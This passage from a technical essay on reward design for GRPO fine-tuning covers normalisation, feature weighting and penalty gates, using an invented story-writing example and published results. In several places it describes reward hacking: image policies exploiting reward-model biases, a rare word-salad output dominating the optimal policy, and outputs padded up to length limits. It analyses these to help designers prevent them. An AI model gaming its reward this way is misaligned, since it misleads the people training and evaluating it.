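|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraphs | 6.92 | 5.10 | 3.55 | 5.72 |
| Words per sentence | 17.08 | 13.44 | 27.09 | 19.73 |
| Semicolons per 100 words | 0.91 | 0.15 | 1.44 | 0.93 |
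| Question and exclamation marks per 100 words | 1.11 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| Different words / total words | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Mean of the 12 style scores | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Rubric score (human = 10) | 10.0 | 2.8 | 8.2 | 8.2 |

Training on the rubric alone doubled sentence length, to ten words above the human average. Adding the style factor removed most of that distortion and left the rubric score unchanged. The unchanged rubric score is better evidence than the improvement from 0.61 to 0.71, because the model was trained on the measure that improved, while the rubric score came from a different language model than the one used in training. In a blind comparison, the researchers themselves preferred the rubric-trained model's story to the untrained model's in 19 of 20 pairs. That comparison did not include the style factor, so it doesn't show whether readers would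 notice the difference.

The human score of 1.00 is also a misleading ceiling, because it comes from comparing each passage with itself. If the features were normally distributed and the floor were 0, two unrelated human passages would score about 0.87 against each other. The trained model scores 0.71, which is still lower.

Some features barely moved. The model used less than a third as many question and exclamation marks as the human authors, and its vocabulary became slightly less varied than under the rubric alone. The formula allows both. A feature within one standard deviation of the human value already gets the full score, so moving it closer doesn't raise the reward. And because the factor averages 12 scores, a feature that scores 0 lowers the reward by only a twelfth. A designer who cares about a particular feature would have to give it a larger weight or multiply the scores instead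 of averaging them.

Rewarding closeness to the feature values of human writing has drawbacks for creative work. In the invented example, readers preferred stories with a more varied vocabulary, and a target at the human average ignores that preference. A story that is typical on every feature gets full marks however dull it is, and even nonsense can get full marks. Shuffling the words of a typical story doesn't change its vocabulary diversity or concreteness, so only the semantic distance might reveal the damage. Li and colleagues can tolerate this because they multiply the style factor by a rubric score, which falls when the text makes no sense. A purely rule-based reward has no rubric score, so a target band would work better there as a limit on a feature than as the feature's entire score.

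### GRPO normalises the total again

GRPO rescales the sum of the features within each group, so the overall size of the reward has no effect on training. A feature's influence depends on how much of the variation in reward within the group comes from it.

If the parts vary independently, the correlation between one part and the total is

part's standard deviation / √(sum of all the parts' squared standard deviations)

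Suppose two uncorrelated parts have standard deviations of 0.9 and 0.1 within a group. Their correlations with the total are 0.99 and 0.11, so the advantages follow the first part almost perfectly and barely depend on the second. This can happen even if the parts have the same spread in the reference set. For example, a language model's stories for one prompt may all be about equally concrete but differ a good deal in vocabulary. The policy will then learn about vocabulary and very little about concreteness, whatever the weights.

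*MO-GRPO* (2025) bases a training method on this argument. According to the paper, GRPO with several rewards is prone to optimising one at the expense of the others, so the method automatically rescales each reward according to its variance. The paper's analysis shows that this makes every reward contribute evenly and preserves the order of preferences. In the example, both correlations become 0.71. The method did better than ordinary GRPO on simple choice problems, machine translation from English into Japanese and Chinese, and instruction following.

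Equal contributions are a sensible default, but a feature that correlates with ratings at 0.40 should probably count for more than one at 0.20. The weights, which the next section covers, have to be applied after the rescaling. The designer can also get most of the benefit of rescaling without updating the statistics during training. Before training, the untrained policy writes several stories for each of a few hundred prompts, and the designer measures each feature's standard deviation within prompts and uses those fixed values throughout. Each feature then starts out with the influence its weight suggests, and the scale doesn't change as the policy does. The scale still needs checking occasionally, since a feature's spread can shrink or grow during training.

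Summing the rewards before normalising can also give an output that meets every rule the same advantage as one that meets only half of them. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with two outputs and two rules, each worth 1 point if met and 0 if not. In one group, the first output meets neither rule and the second meets one, so the totals are (0, 1). In another group, the first again meets neither but the second meets both, so the totals are (0, 2). GRPO gives both groups advantages of −0.71 and +0.71, using the standard deviation that divides by n − 1.

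Their method, GDPO, normalises each reward within the group before adding the results. The group with totals (0, 1) still gets −0.71 and +0.71, because the rule on which both outputs score the same contributes nothing. The group with totals (0, 2) gets −1.41 and +1.41. GDPO then normalises these sums over the whole batch so that they do not grow with the number of rewards. This step preserves the difference between the two groups because it divides both by the same number. Without this step, training occasionally failed to converge.

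Another of the paper's examples does not work. Three outputs each earn one point, two of them from the first rule and the third from the second, so GRPO gives them all an advantage of zero. Liu and colleagues write that GDPO would give non-zero advantages here, but each output's normalised values for the two rules are equal and opposite, so they cancel to zero when the rules have equal weights.

The main experiment trained small language models to call external software tools. One reward, either 0 or 1, scored the format of the output, and the other, from −3 to 3, scored the correctness of the call. The model produced four outputs per prompt, and the results are averages over five training runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

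| Training method | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

For a 3-billion-parameter model the gains over GRPO were smaller, from 39.2% to 40.9% in accuracy and from 81.6% to 82.2% in format.

Without the division, the model never learned the format (0%), even though leaving it out seems to solve the original problem, since totals of (0, 1) and (0, 2) then give advantages of ±0.5 and ±1. Liu and colleagues attribute this to instability, but the sizes of the rewards suggest a more specific explanation. Correctness can differ by six points between two outputs and format by only one. When a group differs only in format, dividing by the standard deviation turns that one point into a full-sized advantage. Without the division, the advantage stays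 small compared with those from correctness.

The unequal ranges also make the comparison between GRPO and GDPO harder to interpret. GDPO put the two rewards on one scale and GRPO did not, so part of GDPO's gain may come from scaling that a designer could have done by hand. A second experiment, on mathematics problems, did not have this difference in range. It gave a reward of 0 or 1 for a correct answer and another of 0 or 1 for staying under 4,000 tokens. Across three models and five tests, GDPO was more accurate in 10 of the 15 comparisons, less accurate in 4 and equal in 1, and it broke the length limit less often in all 15. Separate normalisation therefore seems to have a real but modest advantage.

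The same problem can affect measured features, even though exact ties are common with rewards of 0 and 1 and rare with z-scores. In *BalCapRL*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) tested image captions with three continuous rewards, for accuracy, completeness and quality of language. They prove that when GRPO adds the rewards first, an output's advantage depends on its individual rewards only through their total. An accurate caption that leaves out details can therefore get the same advantage as a complete one with errors.

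A designer who writes a weighted sum has already decided that some amount of one feature is worth some amount of another. Normalising each reward separately still produces a weighted sum within each group, but the weight wₖ on reward k is divided by the group's standard deviation for that reward. The features still trade off against each other, but at a different rate.

The change in rate made a large difference in the caption experiment. DCScore measures a caption's accuracy and completeness, CaptionQA measures how useful it is for answering questions, and CapArena measures how well it does in direct comparisons.

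| 3-billion-parameter model | DCScore | CaptionQA | CapArena | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 43.3 | 70.0 | −34.0 | 131 |
| Trained, rewards summed first | 38.0 | 67.0 | −71.8 | 96 |
| Trained, rewards normalised separately | 52.0 | 75.0 | −12.0 | 203 |

When the rewards were summed first, training left the model worse than before on all three measures. Ye and colleagues blame the loss of fine-grained signals. The shorter captions fit a simpler explanation, in which the policy learned to avoid mistakes by saying less, and accuracy outweighed completeness because its reward varied more. They don't test the two explanations against each other. Either way, rewards that all run from 0 to 1 can still be badly out of balance within a group.

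The one musical example is Kim and colleagues' system, which rewards code for reproducing the right notes and for being readable. They included the readability reward because a policy rewarded only for the notes can write out every note literally, producing accurate code that is hard to read and edit. They trained the model with GDPO, which normalises the two rewards separately. It is important that neither reward dominates, because each guards against a different failure.

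### When a group's scores are almost equal

Dividing by the group's standard deviation preserves weak signals, as the tool-calling results suggest, but it also amplifies meaningless differences. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in image generation in *Pref-GRPO*. Reward models often give nearly identical scores to several images made from the same prompt. GRPO scales these tiny gaps up to advantages of normal size, which the paper calls an "illusory advantage". In their derivation, the strength of the update is proportional to 1/σ, so halving the standard deviation of the scores doubles the effect of any given gap.

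The images deteriorated while the reward scores rose. Training on the reward model HPSv2 oversaturated the colours, and training on another, UnifiedReward, made the pictures unnaturally dark. Training on HPSv2 also lowered the model's score on a 600-prompt test of how well images match their descriptions, from 61.3 to 58.8. Adding a second reward to HPSv2 reduced the damage but did not remove it. Wang and colleagues argue that capping the advantages would not be enough either, because it makes each step smaller without changing its direction.

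The direction of the small gaps matters more than their account suggests. If the gaps were just noise, they would point in different directions from one group to the next and largely cancel out. But the pictures became steadily darker, so the reward model must have scored dark images slightly but consistently higher. In groups with no better signal, amplification trained the policy on that bias at full strength. Hand-written features have consistent biases of the same kind. For example, one extra rare word always raises vocabulary diversity.

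Wang and colleagues replaced the scores with win rates. A model compares every pair of images in the group, and each image's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. The test score rose to 69.5, compared with 63.6 for the best model trained on ordinary scores, and the visible faults disappeared. The improvement can't be attributed to win rates alone, because they also used a different model to judge the images.

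Win rates would not help a formula, because a formula would prefer whichever of two stories scored higher, even if the difference were one word. If eight outputs have a clear order, their win rates are always 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1, whether the outputs differ greatly or hardly at all. The benefit has to come from a judge that ranks close pairs more reliably than it scores single images.

For a rule-based reward, a floor under the standard deviation deals with the problem more directly, and it can apply to the total as well as to single features. With a floor of 0.1, rewards of 0.39, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.41 produce advantages of −0.1, 0, 0 and +0.1 instead of −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41, while a group with a spread above 0.1 is unaffected. To set the floor, the designer can make small, harmless edits to a few dozen stories, such as replacing one word with a synonym, and measure how much the score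 changes. If such edits typically change it by 0.05, a difference of 0.05 between two stories is not evidence that one is better, and the floor should be well above 0.05.

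## Setting the weights

Once the features share a scale, the weights set the rate of exchange between them. With weights of 0.40 on semantic distance and 0.20 on concreteness, a story can lose two standard deviations of concreteness for every one it gains in distance and keep the same score. Some designers pick the weights by judgement, as in *CreativeGame*. A designer with human ratings has four other common choices:

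- equal weights, once the sign of each feature is known;
- correlation weights, proportional to each feature's correlation with the ratings;
- regression weights, whose weighted sum best predicts the ratings;
- preference weights, fitted so that the sum picks the output people preferred from each pair.

In the invented 100-word story example, the first three give these results:

| Weights | Vocabulary diversity | Semantic distance | Concreteness | Score's correlation with ratings |
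|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.44 |
| Correlation | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| Regression | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.45 |

Fitting the weights by regression cuts the weight on vocabulary diversity by more than two thirds and leaves the weight on concreteness unchanged, but the score predicts ratings almost exactly as well as before.

### Counting the same thing twice

Vocabulary diversity and semantic distance correlate at 0.60, so a story one standard deviation above the mean on distance is, on average, 0.6 standard deviations above it on diversity. Under correlation weights, such a story earns 0.40 for distance and an average of 0.18 (0.30 × 0.6) for diversity, a total of 0.58. A story one standard deviation above the mean on concreteness earns 0.20. Distance is therefore worth 2.9 times as much as concreteness, although its correlation with ratings is only twice as large.

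Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, give the general formula. When the features are standardised, the covariance between feature k and the weighted sum is

wₖ + Σⱼ≠ₖ wⱼρⱼₖ

where ρⱼₖ is the correlation between features j and k. In matrix form this is Σw, with Σ now standing for the table of correlations among the features. Every feature gets its own weight plus a share of the weight on anything that overlaps with it.

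Regression weights remove the double counting. They are the solution of Σw = r, where r lists the features' correlations with ratings. For the example, the equations are

- w₁ + 0.6w₂ = 0.30
- 0.6w₁ + w₂ = 0.40
- w₃ = 0.20

and the solution is 0.09, 0.34 and 0.20. Diversity gets a small weight because most of its correlation with ratings comes through semantic distance. If the designer subtracts from each story's diversity the amount that its distance predicts, what remains correlates with ratings at only 0.075. *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (2026) uses the same subtraction to add a learned reward model to a list of scored criteria. It keeps only the part of the model's score that the criteria can't predict, because adding the whole score would reward the same qualities twice.

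GRPO's normalisation doesn't correct this imbalance. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) point out in *CorrGRPO* that overlapping rewards make the total vary more, so dividing by its standard deviation shrinks every advantage in the group. In the example, the overlap raises the standard deviation of the score from 0.54 to 0.66. But the division scales every story's advantage by the same factor, so semantic distance still counts 2.9 times as much as concreteness.

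### Why rated stories barely separate the schemes

The correlation between a weighted sum and the ratings is

(w · r) / √(wᵀΣw)

For correlation weights, this is 0.29 / 0.66 = 0.44. Changing the weights changes the top and bottom of the fraction together, so the result moves very little. The scores from correlation weights and regression weights correlate with each other at 0.97, so they rank most stories in nearly the same order. Even if the designer knew both sets of weights exactly, they would need about 1,000 rated stories for an even chance of detecting that the regression weights predict better.

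Robyn Dawes made this point about prediction in general in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). He called a linear model improper if its weights were set by something other than statistical optimisation, such as intuition or a decision to weight everything equally. In problems such as predicting graduate students' performance, equal weights on standardised predictors often did about as well on new cases as regression weights. It mattered more to choose relevant predictors and to know whether each was positively or negatively related to the outcome. In *The Superiority of Simple Alternatives to Regression for Social Science Predictions*, Dana and Dawes (2004) compared regression with several simple schemes, including correlation weights. They advised against using regression weights for prediction unless the error was very small by the standards of social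 science. The three features in the example leave almost 80% of the variation in ratings of creative work unexplained, so the error there is far too large to meet that condition.

Regression weights do worse in practice than in theory because the designer has to estimate them from a sample. With 100 rated stories, the estimated weights in the example would predict the ratings of new stories at about 0.44 on average, which is no better than equal weights. Individual weights are even less reliable. The true weight on vocabulary diversity is 0.09, but about one in five samples of 100 stories would give a negative estimate. With 400 stories, about one in twenty would. The plain correlation between diversity and ratings would be negative in only about one in a thousand samples of 100 stories, because estimating it doesn't require separating two overlapping features.

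A wrong sign does little harm when the formula only predicts ratings, because the weight is small and semantic distance compensates for it. But in training, a negative weight rewards the policy for using a less varied vocabulary. A designer who uses regression should therefore compute an interval for each weight, and either set uncertain weights to zero or constrain all weights to be non-negative.

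### Weights from preference pairs

People often find it easier to choose between two stories than to rate one. If each pair answers the same prompt, the comparison also removes differences between prompts, which suits GRPO. The usual model, named after Bradley and Terry, gives the probability that a reader prefers story A to story B as

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w · (z_A − z_B)))

The designer picks the weights that make the observed choices most probable. Like regression, this fits all the weights together, so it corrects for overlap. If readers in the example chose the story they would have rated higher, the weights would have roughly the same proportions as the regression weights, and the same weakness when two features are hard to tell apart.

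In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI used a related method to train a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests politely and answer harmless ones. The work is now mainly of historical interest. They had a language model estimate the probability that a response had each of a list of simple properties, such as containing an apology or judging the user. They then added a weighted sum of 18 to 23 such features, depending on the kind of response required, to the score of a reward model trained on helpfulness.

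The preference pairs needed no human raters. For each of about 6,700 prompts, the team generated four responses whose order followed from the rules. For a request that the chatbot should refuse, these were an ideal refusal, two refusals with faults such as a judgemental tone, and a response with the forbidden content. The fit minimised a hinge loss, which for each pair is

max(0, 1 + total reward of the worse response − total reward of the better one)

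The loss is zero once the better response scores at least one point higher than the worse one, so pairs already that far apart stop affecting the weights. With so few weights, fitting them took a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per category were enough for a low error rate.

The team also trained models with weights set by hand. They gave each of five classes of response a weight, from 1 for an ideal response to −1 for one with forbidden content. A second version multiplied all the weights by ten.

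| Weights | Responses without forbidden content | Harmless requests answered | Refusals in the ideal style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted | 94.5% | 93.7% | 76.7% |
| Set by hand | 96.2% | 90.3% | 2.9% |
| Set by hand, times ten | 98.6% | 87.7% | 67.5% |

(The headings of the first two columns in the published table seem to be swapped, since the figures otherwise contradict the text.) A summary score that combines these columns hardly distinguishes the three, at 94.1, 93.1 and 92.9, but the style of their refusals differs greatly. The smaller hand-set weights left refusal style close to the 0% from training on the helpfulness model alone, probably because that model's score outweighed them. When a formula is added to a learned score, the overall size of the formula's weights matters as well as their proportions.

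The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the fitting method, since the hand-set version also used fewer features. The pairs came from rules the designers had already written, so the fitted weights reproduce the designers' ranking and don't show what readers like. Mu and colleagues expected the approach to be harder to apply to subjective tasks such as writing a good essay. For stories, the equivalent would be to rank good stories above deliberately damaged ones, which would mostly yield weights that distinguish prose from nonsense.

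### Weights that use no ratings

Some methods set the weights using only the scores. Li, Chen and colleagues (*ENCORE*, 2026) had a language model rate about 70,000 pairs of chatbot responses against ten safety rules. They computed the entropy of each rule's ratings, which is zero if the rule always receives the same rating and highest if every rating is equally common. Rules with higher entropy were worse at picking the response that people preferred. Across the ten rules, entropy and accuracy correlated at −0.84 on one data set and −0.96 on another.

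ENCORE therefore gives rule k a weight proportional to exp(−Hₖ/τ), with τ = 2. The correction is mild. A rule with ratings spread evenly over five values (entropy 1.61) gets a little over half the weight of a rule that gets the same rating 90% of the time and a single other rating otherwise (entropy 0.33).

On the safety section of RewardBench, a test of whether a reward model prefers the right response, the weights gave these accuracies:

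| Weights on the ten rules | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random | 84.2% |
| Equal | 85.5% |
| Chosen by a trained network | 86.0% |
| Entropy-based | 88.5% |

Most of the gain over equal weights came from one of the five tasks, where accuracy rose from 79.4% to 91.9%. With a different underlying model, entropy weights again did best, at 83.1% against 77.7% for equal weights. No policy was trained on any of these rewards, so the weights remain untested under optimisation.

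The theoretical argument for ENCORE is weaker than the measurements. Li and colleagues prove that a rule gets almost no weight in a Bradley–Terry fit if it doesn't rate better responses higher, and they treat such a rule as having maximum entropy. But a rule could use all five ratings equally often and still always rate the better response higher. A rule that gives every response the same rating has zero entropy, so ENCORE would give it the largest weight even though it can't distinguish between responses. The correlation they found may well come from how language models rate safety, where an even spread of ratings could be a sign of guessing.

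Entropy weighting is of little use for a reward made of measured features. After standardisation, features with roughly normal distributions have almost the same entropy, so the method would give them almost equal weights.

*MatrixReward* (2026) treats spread in the opposite way, giving a criterion more weight if the current outputs differ more on it. It also gives a criterion less weight if its scores correlate with those of other criteria. Before any adjustment for spread, this overlap part of the formula would give the three features in the story example weights of 0.29, 0.29 and 0.42. These weights reduce the double counting, but the largest goes to concreteness, the feature with the weakest link to ratings. Even so, the score they produce would correlate with ratings at 0.43, which again shows how little one can learn about a set of weights from this correlation. The method combines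 its weights with prior ones because, on their own, they don't reflect how important a criterion is.

### What the weights do in training

A formula used for prediction scores stories that already exist. In training, the policy changes its stories to score higher on the formula, and different weights produce different changes.

The effect can be worked out for a policy trained with a KL penalty. Let π₀(y) be the probability that the starting model writes story y, and π(y) the probability under the trained policy. Training maximises the average, over the policy's stories, of

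R(y) − β log(π(y) / π₀(y))

Now define a new policy, π*, by multiplying each story's starting probability by exp(R/β):

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging gives R(y) = β log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z. Substituting this into the objective leaves

β log Z − β × KL(π, π*)

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The KL divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when π and π* are the same, so the best possible policy is π*. With β = 0.2, an extra 0.2 points of reward makes a story e (about 2.7) times as likely relative to the others.

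Suppose that the reward is the plain feature score, with no gates, and that the starting model's stories have the same means and correlations as the reference set. If the features are also jointly normal, their density is proportional to exp(−½zᵀΣ⁻¹z). Multiplying by exp(w · z/β) and completing the square gives another normal distribution with the same correlations, whose means have moved by

Σw/β

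This is the double-counting formula divided by β, so training will push each feature in proportion to its overlap with the score. For regression weights, Σw = r, so each feature rises in proportion to its own correlation with ratings.

The table gives the rise in diversity, distance and concreteness, in that order. Each figure has to be divided by β.

| Weights | Reward used as it is | Reward divided by its standard deviation |
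|---|---|---|
| Equal (0.30 each) | 0.48, 0.48, 0.30 | 0.78, 0.78, 0.49 |
| Correlation | 0.54, 0.58, 0.20 | 0.82, 0.88, 0.30 |
| Regression | 0.30, 0.40, 0.20 | 0.66, 0.88, 0.44 |

With β = 0.2 and an unmodified reward, correlation weights raise average diversity by 2.7 standard deviations, from 0.70 to about 0.84, and regression weights raise it by 1.5 standard deviations, to about 0.78. Average semantic distance rises from 0.60 to 0.83 with correlation weights and to 0.76 with regression weights. Hardly any of the human stories have a semantic distance above 0.83, so correlation weights move the average story to the edge of the range that readers have rated.

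Part of that gap arises because the correlation weights are larger overall, and a designer could remove that part by raising β. GRPO removes it automatically by dividing the reward by its standard deviation, as in the last column. Correlation weights then raise diversity by about a quarter more than regression weights do, and concreteness by about a third less. If ratings kept rising linearly with the features, this difference would barely affect readers' average ratings, which would rise by 0.44/β under equal or correlation weights and by 0.45/β under regression weights. The numerators are the same as the offline correlations. The choice of weights matters because ratings eventually stop rising linearly, and the weights determine which feature reaches that point first.

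### Testing the formula on trained models

*PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) sets out this derivation and uses it to predict the result of training on a new reward without doing the training. If a reward is a weighted sum of others, its best policy can be built from the best policies for those rewards. For each story, one divides its probability under each single-reward policy by its probability under the starting model, raises each ratio to the power of that reward's weight, and multiplies the results together.

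To test this, they trained 20 copies of a 0.6-billion-parameter language model with GRPO and a KL penalty, each on one reward computed by code. The rewards included vocabulary diversity, readability and average sentence length, all converted to z-scores. They then trained more models on 32 weighted mixtures of 2 to 16 of these rewards, and compared each model with the prediction made for it.

The predicted gain in reward differed from the trained model's gain by a median of 19%. In all 32 cases, the predicted policy was closer to the trained one in KL divergence than the starting model was, with a median distance about a quarter of the starting model's. Training was repeated with a different random seed for nine mixtures. The second run's reward differed from the first run's by the same median amount as the prediction did, but the second run was closer than the prediction on six of the nine.

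These results support the formula as a rough description of how weighted rewards combine, but the predictions had to be scaled up because GRPO discards the size of the reward and the plain product moved too little. Also, on reward alone, the model trained on the most heavily weighted feature did about as well. The experiment didn't test the shift of Σw/β for normal features, and nobody rated the outputs.

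They also found that the 20 policies differed from the starting model in only about half as many effective directions as there were in the rewards' scores. Two features that look fairly independent in a reference set may therefore still push a policy towards similar text, so a correlation matrix measured before training can understate double counting.

### Where the normal assumption fails

The normal model is reasonable near the middle of the data but can be badly wrong in the tails. For example, vocabulary diversity can't exceed 1, which is six standard deviations above the mean. Correlations among ordinary stories may also disappear among extreme ones. And with caps, gates or the function f, the reward is no longer a simple sum.

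Rare outputs with very high scores cause the largest errors. Suppose the starting model writes the word salad from the previous section once in 10,000 stories, and its other stories are normally distributed. The salad scores 3.10 under correlation weights. With β = 0.2, the best policy multiplies its relative probability by exp(3.10/0.2), or about 5.4 million. After dividing by Z, the salad makes up 70% of the policy's output, which the formula for the means does not predict. Under regression weights with the same β, the share is 7%. Lowering β until the ordinary stories move as far as they did under correlation weights raises the share to 22%.

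Correlation weights favour the salad so strongly because it scores very well on the two double-counted features. Training may stop before reaching this optimum, but the policy is likely to produce the salad at some point. A run of 235,000 outputs, the number Deshpande and colleagues used for each model, would contain about 23 salads even if their probability never increased. Hamidieh and colleagues warn that in their own method, too, a rare exploit missing from the sample used to fit the weights can dominate the result. No set of positive weights rules this out.

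### When correcting for overlap reverses a reward

Regression weights also carry a risk that the normal model does not capture. If diversity and distance correlated at 0.80 instead of 0.60, the regression weight on diversity would be −0.06, even though readers prefer stories with a varied vocabulary. Under the normal model, diversity would still rise because it correlates with distance. A real policy may find a way to raise distance while cutting diversity, and the formula would reward both changes.

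Olaleye and colleagues saw a reversal of this kind in training. Their method, WAS-PO, multiplies the weights by Σ^(−1/2), which corrects for overlap less strongly than the Σ⁻¹ used in regression. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics with a weight of 1.0 on correct answers and 0.3 on stating the answer in a set format. The format reward counted only when the answer was also correct, so early in training the two rewards correlated at about 0.98. The adjustment changed the weights to 2.94 for correctness and −2.01 for format. Over 500 steps, the average format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13, while accuracy kept rising.

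With two rewards weighted a and b, this adjustment makes the smaller weight negative whenever their correlation exceeds 2ab/(a² + b²). This threshold is 0.55 for the mathematics task and 0.96 for diversity and distance in the story example. Near-perfect correlation did not always cause damage. It occurred at times between two of the rewards in tool-calling runs with three and four rewards, but the policy had little to gain by separating them. In the mathematics task, by contrast, the policy could drop the format without losing any accuracy.

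The correction also didn't produce better models on the tool-calling task. With three rewards, WAS-PO reached a higher training reward than GDPO in all seven runs, but its accuracy on new problems was 43.8%, compared with 44.6% for GDPO, a difference that chance could easily explain. With four rewards, WAS-PO's accuracy was about three points lower than GDPO's. WAS-PO also normalises over the whole batch instead of within each prompt, so these results don't isolate the effect of the weights.

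Merging two features that measure nearly the same thing is safer, and Olaleye and colleagues also recommend it. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) takes a similar approach to criteria written in words. It hides some at random during training so that the policy can't rely on any one of them, and it hides those with similar meanings together. If each were hidden independently 20% of the time, a requirement repeated in three criteria would be absent in less than 1% of cases.

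In the story example, the designer could average the z-scores of diversity and distance and standardise the result. This merged feature correlates with ratings at 0.39 and is uncorrelated with concreteness, so correlation and regression give the same weights, 0.39 for the merged feature and 0.20 for concreteness. The score correlates with ratings at 0.44, about 0.01 less than with the best weights on three separate features. Neither diversity nor distance can get a negative weight, and under the normal model each rises by 0.35/β, compared with 0.54/β and 0.58/β under the original correlation weights.

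## Turning structural rules into penalty gates

In a weighted sum, a story's high score on one feature can make up for a low score on another. It should not make up for a broken structural rule, so the designer leaves structural rules out of the sum and makes each one a gate. For each rule, the designer has to write a check, decide whether near misses get partial credit and choose a multiplier. The designer then combines the multipliers.

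### From a rule to a multiplier

In the invented 100-word story example, a story must be 80 to 120 words long. Word counters treat hyphens and dashes differently, so the check has to fix one way of counting. Similarly, an exact character comparison will fail a story that has the right opening line but uses curly quotation marks instead of straight ones. Running the checks on a few dozen hand-sorted stories will reveal most mistakes of this kind, but not the loopholes that a policy may find later.

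The opening line is either right or wrong, so its gate needs only two values. Length can be wrong by a little or a lot, and 121 words is a much smaller miss than 300. *POLARIS* uses both kinds of gate. Its repetition gate falls linearly from 1 to 0 as a measure of repetition rises from 0 to 0.8. Its length gate is pass/fail and catches only gross failures. When a prompt asks for 2,000 words, the gate removes the quality score of any story under 330 words. The code also subtracts a penalty that starts at 1,650 words and grows as the story gets shorter.

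For the 100-word stories, suppose the length gate equals 1 between 80 and 120 words, falls linearly to 0.25 at 60 and 140 words, and stays at 0.25 beyond those lengths. A wrong opening line also gets a gate value of 0.25. A 130-word story with the correct opening line then keeps 0.625 of its score.

The multiplier determines which rule-keeping stories a rule-breaking story can still beat. Suppose the code first maps the feature score S to a number between 0 and 1 with the logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−S)), which gives an average story 0.5. With a gate of 0.5, a rule-breaking story always scores below 0.5, so it ranks below every above-average story that keeps the rules. With a gate of 0.25, it ranks below every rule-keeping story with a feature score above −1.10. Under the correlation weights, about 95% of stories like those in the reference set have feature scores above that threshold.

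### Combining several gates

Designers usually multiply the gates. If each of six checks has a gate of 0.8, a story that fails one keeps 80% of its score and a story that fails all six keeps 0.8⁶, or 26%. That may be right for six separate faults. But suppose the six checks limit words, characters, tokens, sentences, paragraphs and reading time. A story that is too long could fail all of them and lose 74% of its score for a single fault, while a story with the wrong opening line loses 20%, even though the designer never chose to penalize length that much more.

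An alternative to multiplying the gates is to take the smallest one. *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026) does this for chatbots that play characters, taking the minimum of three checks on format, length and diversity. Each check returns 0 or 1, so the minimum equals the product and any failure gives zero. The two rules differ only for soft gates, which can take values between 0 and 1. With soft gates, the minimum keeps overlapping checks from penalizing the same fault more than once, but it also ignores every fault except the worst. If a story has gates of 0.25 and 0.5, fixing the second fault doesn't raise its reward. It is better to group the checks by fault, take the minimum within each group and multiply across groups.

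Engineers faced the same problem decades before anyone trained language models. Kuhn (2016), in *The desirability Package*, credits the approach to Harrington (1965) and the formulas in his software to Derringer and Suich (1980). A desirability function converts each property of a product to a number d between 0, for an unacceptable value, and 1, for an ideal one. The overall desirability of k properties is their geometric mean:

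D = (d₁ × d₂ × … × dₖ)^(1/k)

If any property is unacceptable, D is zero, however good the others are. For a property with a target T and a lower limit L, Derringer and Suich's function between the two is

d = ((value − L) / (T − L))^s

A matching formula covers values above the target, and anything outside the limits gets zero. With s = 1, the score rises linearly from each limit to the target, and a larger s lowers the scores in between. *Multiple responses*, a page in the engineering handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), works through Derringer and Suich's search for a tyre-tread compound. The best recipe had desirabilities of 0.34 for abrasion resistance, 1.0 for stiffness, 0.49 for stretch and 0.76 for hardness. Their product is 0.127 and their geometric mean 0.596.

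Taking the root doesn't change which recipe is best, because every recipe has the same four properties. It does matter when the result multiplies a separate feature score, because it weakens each gate:

| Values of the six gates | Product | Minimum | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at 0.8, five at 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Six at 0.8 | 0.26 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| One at 0, five at 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

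With a geometric mean, adding a rule weakens all the existing ones, so the designer has to reset the gates whenever the list of rules changes.

The statistics program JMP avoids Derringer and Suich's functions because their corners can cause trouble for its optimiser (*construction of desirability functions*, JMP manual). GRPO uses only the reward's value, not its slope, so corners alone are not a problem, but sudden drops can be.

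### Floors and thresholds

If all four stories in a GRPO group have the wrong opening line, a hard gate gives each of them zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. Suppose their scores before the gate are 0.3, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.7. A gate that multiplies them by 0.05 instead would reduce them to 0.015, 0.025, 0.025 and 0.035. GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation, so the advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41, the same as without a gate. Even a very low floor therefore lets the policy learn from differences among stories that break the rule. If the reward also has a floor under the group's standard deviation, these advantages would shrink, so the gate's floor has to be higher.

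A designer with several soft gates can put a floor φ under their product in two ways:

- replace any product below φ with φ;
- use φ + (1 − φ) × product.

With φ = 0.2, the first version gives 0.2 to a story whose gates multiply to 0.15, and the story can then break more rules without lowering that value. In the second version, the value keeps falling as the product falls. A product of 0.26 gives 0.41, and halving it to 0.13 gives 0.30.

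If feature scores rise as a story approaches a steep threshold, the policy is rewarded for writing close to it. Suppose the score before the gate rises from 0.50 at 100 words to 0.54 at 120, and one more word triggers a gate of 0.5. The best length is exactly 120 words, but a policy that controls length imprecisely does better by aiming lower. If its lengths vary with a standard deviation of 5 words, the best average is about 109 words, and with a standard deviation of 1 it is about 117. As the policy gets better at controlling length, its stories cluster near the limit, and the last few words may be padding.

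The straight-line gate described above still has its best length at 120, but overshooting by a word costs about 4% instead of half the score. A smooth gate moves the best length itself. One such gate is

g = 1 / (1 + e^((words − 120)/5))

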